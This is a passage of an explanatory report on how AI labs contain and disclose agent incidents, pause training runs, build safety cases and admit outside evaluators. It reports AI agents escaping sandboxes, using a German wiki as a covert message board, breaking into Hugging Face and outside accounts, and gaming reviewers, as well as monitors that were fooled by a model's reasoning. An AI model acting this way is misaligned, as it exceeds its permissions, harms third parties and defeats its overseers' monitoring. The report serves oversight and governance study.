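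In late August, researchers from outside OpenAI, including Sydney Von Arx, head of the non-profit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, Reuters reported. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki as a message board. They were doing timed web searches in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The technology site tbreak notes that the researchers could not establish whether the work was training or evaluation.

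The programmer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and started deleting pages, but agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June. Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on 21 June, and activity stopped the next day apart from a short burst in early July. The moderator noticed after nine days, and OpenAI seems to have noticed after about four weeks. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but it is unclear what else the company changed.

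The case that definitely arose in a training run happened on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes an agent that had to answer a question about a blog post's author using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When its searches failed, it found an unguarded route to the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. This appears to be the September case mentioned earlier, in which the monitors quickly alerted a human reviewer.

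The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. It also gave up training that model, even though the scoring had already penalised what the agent did.

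### From containment to disclosure

A laboratory has to contain an incident, preserve the records, decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint, investigate, decide when to restart, and tell people outside the laboratory. The order matters because a hasty repair can destroy evidence, and restarting too soon can repeat the harm.

Containment means stopping the agents as well as closing the gap they used. In early July OpenAI repaired the service that the agents had attacked, but the agents were unchanged and found another way out within a day or so of the restart. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have given investigators two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even after 20 July, containment took time. A laboratory can stop a model only if it knows where every copy is running. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on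 29 July they found one more checkpoint in use.

Containing an incident does not always undo its effects. OpenAI quickly removed the long-running model's post from GitHub, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7. Little harm resulted because the post contained only a better training method for a small model, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous method either.

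The rebuild of the damaged service cleared the agents' message board, but OpenAI had preserved the service's storage first. Preserved files also helped solve the Hugging Face case. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Records also need to be stored where agents can't access them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in readable storage.

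Returning to an earlier checkpoint discards the least training when the fault is recent. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during reinforcement learning, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding too many caveats in order to score well on honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had led to them. If nobody had looked for a month, going back would have meant discarding a month of training. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI stopped training that model and restricted access to its weights.

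A company that rushes to explain an incident can get the cause wrong. In July Anthropic attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation, because Claude had said so repeatedly in its reasoning. Investigators later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

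An internal research model had broken into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. In most reruns it continued the attack, so it may have stopped originally by chance. A company that relied on the first explanation might have focused on labelling its simulations better and done too little about the recklessness.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July relied on repairs to known gaps and came before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI tested its long-running model more carefully before restoring access, replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved with the new safeguards in place. It judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. But the set of replays was small, the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, and the tests covered only faults that OpenAI had already seen. thezvi compares patching one problem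 after another to "sitting on a time bomb". That is a fair warning about relying on patches alone, but OpenAI also kept access limited and monitored, which gave it a chance to catch the next fault.

Late disclosure leaves other people to deal with a problem they can't explain. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Early disclosure also helps competitors, since Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI had described one. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks without making it public. OpenAI replied that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That explains why the report didn't mention the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere. Fortune (2026)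 reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory rules.

### The pauses and their conditions

Both companies halted some of their work while they made repairs:

| Work paused | When | Condition for restart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Secure and attack-test research environments, extend monitoring | Resumed in stages |
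| OpenAI: largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | Study behaviour and safeguards in smaller runs, gather more evidence of alignment | Restarted |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | After the July discoveries | Testers adopt the new practices | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | New classifier, with manual review for some | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
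| OpenAI: all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From late September | Confirm that the gap is closed, carry out more attack tests | No announced end found |

OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra*, gives the date the large run restarted. During the August pauses, OpenAI allowed some Astra training and evaluation to continue where it met the new security standard, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

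It is unclear whether OpenAI has formally ended the September pause. OpenAI has probably resumed some of the work, because in late October it described how it was monitoring frontier RL runs, and it has since published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release doesn't in itself stop a company from training a model further or using it internally.

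Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that good pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that test, the conditions for ending a pause matter more than its length. Somebody can check whether a gap is closed, but "more evidence of alignment" is much vaguer, and OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough.

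Anthropic had set stricter conditions for restarting in the spring. In April it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems, and each one it repaired had to pass a new review before returning to training. In the same period it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its earlier work. Most teams had done so by early summer.

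### A safety case for one run

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that frontier RL runs require a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing a model, including training it, and deploying it. A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the model doesn't exist yet. The evidence has to come from smaller runs and earlier checkpoints, and staff must update the case as the model changes.

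The three parts of OpenAI's proposal cover different stages of a possible accident. Alignment training should make the model less likely to try something harmful, containment should limit what an attempt can reach, and monitoring should reveal an attempt that gets through. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a coding model for three weeks with tools but no internet. Its case might look like this, with a fourth claim about what happens after an alert:

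| Claim | Supporting evidence | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely goes beyond its task | Few breaches in a smaller run, including on impossible tasks | Breaches rise from one checkpoint to the next |
| A model that tries cannot get out | The laboratory's strongest model fails in long, supervised attempts | One successful connection, or a reachable service that nobody tested |
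| Monitors would detect a breach | They find misbehaviour that testers planted, including unfamiliar kinds | They miss a planted case, or the model's reasoning misleads them |
| An alert stops the run in time | In unannounced drills, the run halts within minutes | The run continues after an alert, or nobody knows who should act |

The September incident shows why the last row belongs in the table. OpenAI wrote that its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring apparently did detect the access, but the run continued for hours because the automatic stop failed. A drill might have revealed that fault before the run began.

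A safety case is also weaker than it looks if one cause can defeat several claims. Suppose the run produces 2,000,000 rollouts, the model tries to get out in one of every 1,000, containment fails in 1% of those attempts, and the monitors miss 10% of the escapes. If these failures are independent, the expected number of undetected escapes is

$$2{,}000{,}000\times0.001\times0.01\times0.10=2.$$

Escapes and the monitors' failures to catch them may well not be independent. Anthropic found that its offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was possible. The same faulty reasoning led to the attack and hid it. If the monitors miss 80% of escapes of this kind, the expected number of missed escapes rises from 2 to 16, although tests on other kinds of misbehaviour would still show a 10% miss rate. The agents in the Hugging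 Face attack also shared what they found, which let many of them use the same gap.

### Who can stop a run

On 27 June the on-call staff advised against stopping, and it is not clear who would have decided if they had advised stopping. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings during this period and failed to act on others. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Staff who receive its most severe alerts can now end the experiment themselves at any hour. The company is also working on software that would stop an evaluation if nobody responds, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

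More senior bodies oversee the larger decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, company councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. All of these bodies belong to the company or its parent organisations, so a company that wants to continue a run generally can unless the law prevents it.

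People closer to the work can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer than necessary. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Stopping a run should be easier than restarting it. Suppose any on-call engineer can stop a run, and this leads to two needless three-hour stops a month. The laboratory loses six hours out of about 720, or less than 1% of its training time. It lost far more in the two-week pause in August, which followed an incident that somebody could have interrupted in June. Restarting can wait until a second person, who did not build the run, has checked that the cause is gone.

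### Stopping rules and Anthropic's changed pledge

People who have spent months on a run are badly placed to decide midway how much misbehaviour is too much. Clinical trials have the same problem, because a company testing a drug wants the trial to finish. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who can see how each group of patients is doing when the company cannot. Before the trial begins, they settle how often the committee will look at the results and what would lead it to recommend stopping.

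Repeated checks need a stricter standard than a single one. If a committee looks five times and applies the usual 5% test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule deals with this by asking for very strong evidence early and less later:

$$|Z_k|\ge C\sqrt{\frac{K}{k}}.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the difference between the groups at look $k$, measured in standard errors, and $K$ is the planned number of looks. The constant $C$ keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. With five looks, $C$ is about 2.04, and the threshold falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the results point to harm.

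The committee has to monitor the right outcome, as a trial of two heart drugs shows. Doctors were prescribing the drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped using both in 1989, after patients taking them had died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. The drugs improved the measurement doctors relied on but made the outcome worse, much as reward hacking does.

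A laboratory could write a stopping rule for a training run in the same way. Suppose it reviews 50,000 rollouts a day and, based on a smaller run, expects five serious breaches among them. It decides in advance to stop if it finds 15 or more in one day. If the true average stays at five, the rule will stop fewer than 1% of 30-day runs by chance. If the average triples, the rule has a slightly better than even chance of stopping the run each day. A single unauthorised internet connection should be enough to stop the run. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a model, unlike a drug, can learn to hide the harm it causes, so breaches may become harder to detect during training.

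OpenAI plans something similar. In its technical report, the company promises severity thresholds that will determine whether staff contain a problem at once, correct it during training or deal with it before the next run. It gives no numbers, so outsiders can't judge how strict the thresholds are.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early policies in which companies promised to halt development if their safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic dropped its version of this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

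Supporters of the change inside Anthropic pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They thought some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work, and they put more faith in published safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and outside review. Another argument is that if one careful company stops for a year and its rivals don't, the rivals will have the most capable models at the end of that year, and the world may be no safer.

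One criticism of the change is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise for that situation. A clinical trial's monitoring committee would not let a company keep giving patients a harmful drug because a competitor's trial was nearly finished. Many people had also understood Anthropic's old policy as a commitment to pause alone if necessary, and Anthropic was partly responsible for that impression.

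The argument about competition is reasonable when the danger is that a less careful company will take the lead, but much weaker when the danger comes from the run itself. If a model in training is breaking into other people's computers, stopping the run ends that harm whatever rivals do. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional rule to stop runs it can't contain and made only its longer pauses depend on competitors.

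The August pauses show that a company may still stop some of its work without a binding pledge. But these pauses covered only part of the work and mostly lasted weeks, and two leading competitors were slowing down at the same time. They are weak evidence of what either company would do if it had to stop alone for six months. In its August post, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development across the industry. Such a mechanism would remove Anthropic's main reason for not stopping alone, if someone outside the companies could check that the others had stopped too.

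## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

The companies described so far write their own safety cases and decide when a paused run may restart. Outsiders have tested their models, mostly by sending prompts to a nearly finished model before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such testing is too narrow, because much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. An embedded evaluator works inside the laboratory, with access to its models, records and staff.

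### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, argues that outsiders should assess training runs and not just the final checkpoint. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model with this ability that can also deceive could look harmless in evaluations and behave differently in use. A tester who has only the final checkpoint can't tell such a model from one that behaves well.

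Earlier checkpoints let an evaluator compare versions of a model. As o3's training went on, for example, the model wrote far more often that it was in an alignment test. An evaluator with an early and a late checkpoint could run the same tests on a version that rarely recognises them and on one that often does. If misbehaviour falls only where recognition rises, the improvement is suspect. Training records also show which behaviour the scoring rewarded, even if the finished model behaves well. A final test can also come too late to prevent some harm, since the agent that reached the internet in September did so in the middle of a run.

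Apollo concedes that a developer knows its own training runs far better than an outsider could. But it argues that studying how scheming emerges takes different skills from building models, and that developers don't compete on those skills. One outside group could therefore build up the expertise and use it at several companies, but only if such assessments become normal. An outsider could also examine trade secrets and publish only the conclusion. That would protect the developer, but readers would have to trust the outsider, much as they now have to trust METR's estimate of how much AI has contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

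### Checking a developer's claims

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which the two announced in November, tests four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can support or refute, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The claim should also state its assumptions and limits.

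The first claim shows what access to training adds. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each score $r_i$ with the average of all $n$ attempts:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempt $i$. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times. In two attempts it gets round a restriction and scores 1. Of the six honest attempts, one scores 1 and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.375, so $A$ is 0.625 for each attempt that broke the rules and averages about −0.21 for the honest ones. Training on this task therefore teaches the model to break rules. An evaluator could repeat the calculation for thousands of tasks, but the result would still depend on whether the search recognised every kind of rule-breaking.

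The third claim is harder to confirm because it requires showing that something never happened. An evaluator who reads $n$ randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt can be 95% confident only that attempts occur in fewer than about $3/n$ of sessions. After 10,000 sessions with no attempt, that limit is 0.03%, or up to 3,000 attempts in ten million sessions. Even Anthropic's first large search of its own transcripts missed a case.

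Claim-checking can produce results that the developer does not welcome. In May, METR published its view that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The method's weakness is that the developer usually writes the claims, so an evaluator can check all four of Apollo's claims carefully and never examine a danger that none of them covers.

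### METR's report on four companies

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's earlier approach, in which outside experts tested early versions of a model before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

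METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, but METR lists several limits on its independence. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information. METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. Leaving out such claims is ordinary editorial caution. The silent exit is more troubling, because a fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR found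 and left without readers knowing.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another non-profit. They first spent two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones. They couldn't read all the material in that time and had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents.

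The evaluators' report described the agents as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three evaluators, wrote that the agents' analysis often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. The evaluators were using AI to find out what other AIs had been doing, which Kelsey Piper expects to become normal. More time on site would have let them check more of the agents' statements against the original transcripts, but it would not have removed the problem, because the quantity of records grows with the number of agents a laboratory runs.

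METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's monitors between 21 July and 11 August, each sending one researcher. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

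That pilot had stricter redaction rules than some earlier evaluations, because the evaluators could not independently tell readers that OpenAI had removed something. In June, METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the autumn, METR got better terms from Anthropic. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

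### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that his company would bring in independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first step, on 18 September, was a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how evaluators could use employee-level access to watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, talk to staff directly, check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

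That is far more money than a small non-profit could spend, and the work requires staff. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to avoid findings that would frighten customers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic gives some idea of what such access could look like. But the study began before the pledge, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the two are separate in a post quoted by ETV Bharat. McCandlish says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, but it did not have employee-level access. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

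Google has worked on the opposite problem, keeping an evaluator's secrets from the developer. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them, even by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, published in August, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Hiding the prompts makes a test harder to game, but an evaluator still needs other access to learn what happened in training. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, had already argued that credible audits need deep and secure access to private information.

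The two pledges left most of the practical questions open. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which appeared nine days later, groups these questions under seven headings: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation (whom an evaluator can turn to about an urgent problem). It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalation. It also recommends that the assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models.

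### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi, cited earlier as thezvi, quotes most of the terms:

| Assessor | Question | Length and staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
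| METR | What misaligned behaviour arose in OpenAI's largest RL run, including any that its monitors missed? | Not given | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal about faults in training? | Not given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work progresses; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
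| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some staff | No public results about models used only internally |

The assessments differ considerably in how well they work as a check on OpenAI. Apollo's is closest to an audit because it starts from claims and ends in public reports. METR has a narrower subject but is allowed to set its own priorities within the run and change its searches as it learns more. Goodfire builds tools for interpreting a model's activations, and its assessment looks more like engineering help. Zvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to audit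 a company that might buy it.

Transluce's restriction matters more than the shortness of its visit. A laboratory may never release the model that writes its training code, but that model can influence every later one. If Transluce finds that the tests work badly on such a model, the public will not hear about it. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, partly on how test results affect release decisions.

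The four agreements cover Charnock and colleagues' recommendations on alignment well and those on monitoring in part. None centres on agents' permissions or security controls, even though agents got past those controls in OpenAI's 2026 incidents. Periods of six weeks or four months also fall far short of continuous assessment.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on a secure workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the assessments to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

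### No Slack, and approved interviewees

Critics mostly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who helped uncover the messages on the German wiki, pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. She added that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo and Transluce depend on lists of approved people. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

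OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims.

Ahmad's answer is reasonable for questions about a model, since Apollo can study training incentives without reading anyone's messages, but it is weaker for questions about the company. An evaluator could hardly learn from rollouts why OpenAI failed to act on the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack, because the failure lay in what people told one another. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and its Slack holds private conversations that no auditor needs, but the company could still let assessors search the channels that deal with incidents and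 monitoring.

The rules on publication have a similar gap. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could check the monitor's records. If it has no access to those records and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but readers may never learn that the monitor was off.

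Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not neutral, but these points come from the published terms.

A more basic omission, as Zvi points out, is that none of the assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI had raised this question itself in September, when its priorities for assessors included, according to Constantin, whether the team running a project had followed the conditions of its safety case. Two days before OpenAI published those priorities, a run had continued for hours after it should have stopped automatically. An assessor checking compliance could have asked when anyone last tested the automatic stop.

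Evaluators also have conflicts of interest to manage. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access and computing. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These rules address money but not an evaluator's need to be invited back, which METR says affected how it designed its report on the four companies.

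### The dismissed researchers

Three of the strongest critics were safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Zvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and leaves open whether they were justified.

Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were listed first on the paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators. In a fuller copy of the radio report, HeadTopics' *OpenAI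 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly.

The published terms support Balesni and Korbak's main point that this is not employee-level access. Having lost their jobs, they may judge the company harshly, but they saw the negotiations or the earlier investigation from inside. The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, also give remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. A list of approved interviewees adds to that caution, so an evaluator could talk to everyone on it and still hear only what people consider safe to say.

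### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for alignment assessments in October, so outsiders can check how much of what it wanted it received. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment to help establish the worst things a developer's agents could plausibly do. Evaluators running their own experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example.

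The agreement covers one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is less than METR proposed. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

The largest RL run is a sensible place to start because a new habit there could do the most damage later. But only one of the OpenAI incidents described earlier definitely arose in a training run, and that may not have been the largest run. METR could study its one run thoroughly and still learn nothing about incidents like the others. It could also find the same habit in that run and have no way to learn whether the finished model kept it.

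### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Other industries have had outsiders working inside companies for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, typically at least two at each site. They are federal employees paid by the commission, which bills each plant by the hour for the inspectors assigned to it.

Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires a plant to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. The plant must provide free office space on request, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors report to an NRC regional office, and the NRC publishes most inspection reports. To keep inspectors from growing too close to a plant, the NRC has limited their stay at one site to seven years.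 It also bars them from owning shares in the companies it regulates.

Large American banks have resident examiners. Those at national banks work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency funded by fees from banks rather than by Congress. The National Bank Act lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They report to the OCC, which sends its findings to the bank's managers and directors but keeps them from the public. The OCC rotates the examiners in charge of the largest banks. Federal law restricts loans from a bank to its examiners, and senior examiners must generally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined.

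These protections don't always work. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, although inspectors had been at the plant for years. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the commission had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to spare the plant's owner the cost. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London while dozens of OCC examiners worked at the bank. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left the losing portfolio's performance out of its regular reports to the OCC. In 2019, Congress's audit office was still advising the OCC to guard better against regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates.

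The bank case supports the critics who want assessors to choose what they read. The nuclear case shows a different weakness, because the pressure that delayed the inspection affected the commission as well as the people at the plant. Rotating Apollo's or METR's staff would do little if the organisation itself needed to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Both comparisons fail in several ways. A nuclear inspector can check a valve against written requirements in the plant's licence, and the valve will probably be the same next month. Nobody has written comparable requirements for a training run, and the model changes every day. An inspector can also look at a plant's equipment in person, while an evaluator has millions of rollouts to review and may need AI agents to read them. Bank examiners can keep their findings confidential because the OCC can make a bank change its behaviour, but an assessor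 without that power relies on publication to pressure a company.

The largest difference is legal. A plant that refused to let an inspector in would violate the conditions under which it operates, and the NRC could order it to shut down. OpenAI's assessors have access under agreements whose scope required OpenAI's consent. If Apollo found that a run was teaching a model to subvert its developers, it could tell OpenAI and later publish the finding, but OpenAI would still decide whether to stop the run.

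## Laws and proposals for overseeing recursive self-improvement

OpenAI's assessors have access because OpenAI agreed to it, and a law could require that access. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that rules tied to public release would help much. Laboratories use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, so such rules miss the period when a model is already doing research. However, the main laws impose several duties that begin at different points, and some already apply to models that are never released.

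| Law | When duties begin | Model still in training | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Partly | Yes, mostly through confidential reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Partly | Yes, much as in California |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the developer means to sell it in the EU | Mostly no |

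### California and New York

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Among other duties, SB-53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before making it available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. This requirement does not apply to a model that only the company's own researchers use.

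The law's other duties start earlier. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use.

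Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of their frontier models (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another agreed schedule (California Legislature's analysis of the bill), and the public does not see them.

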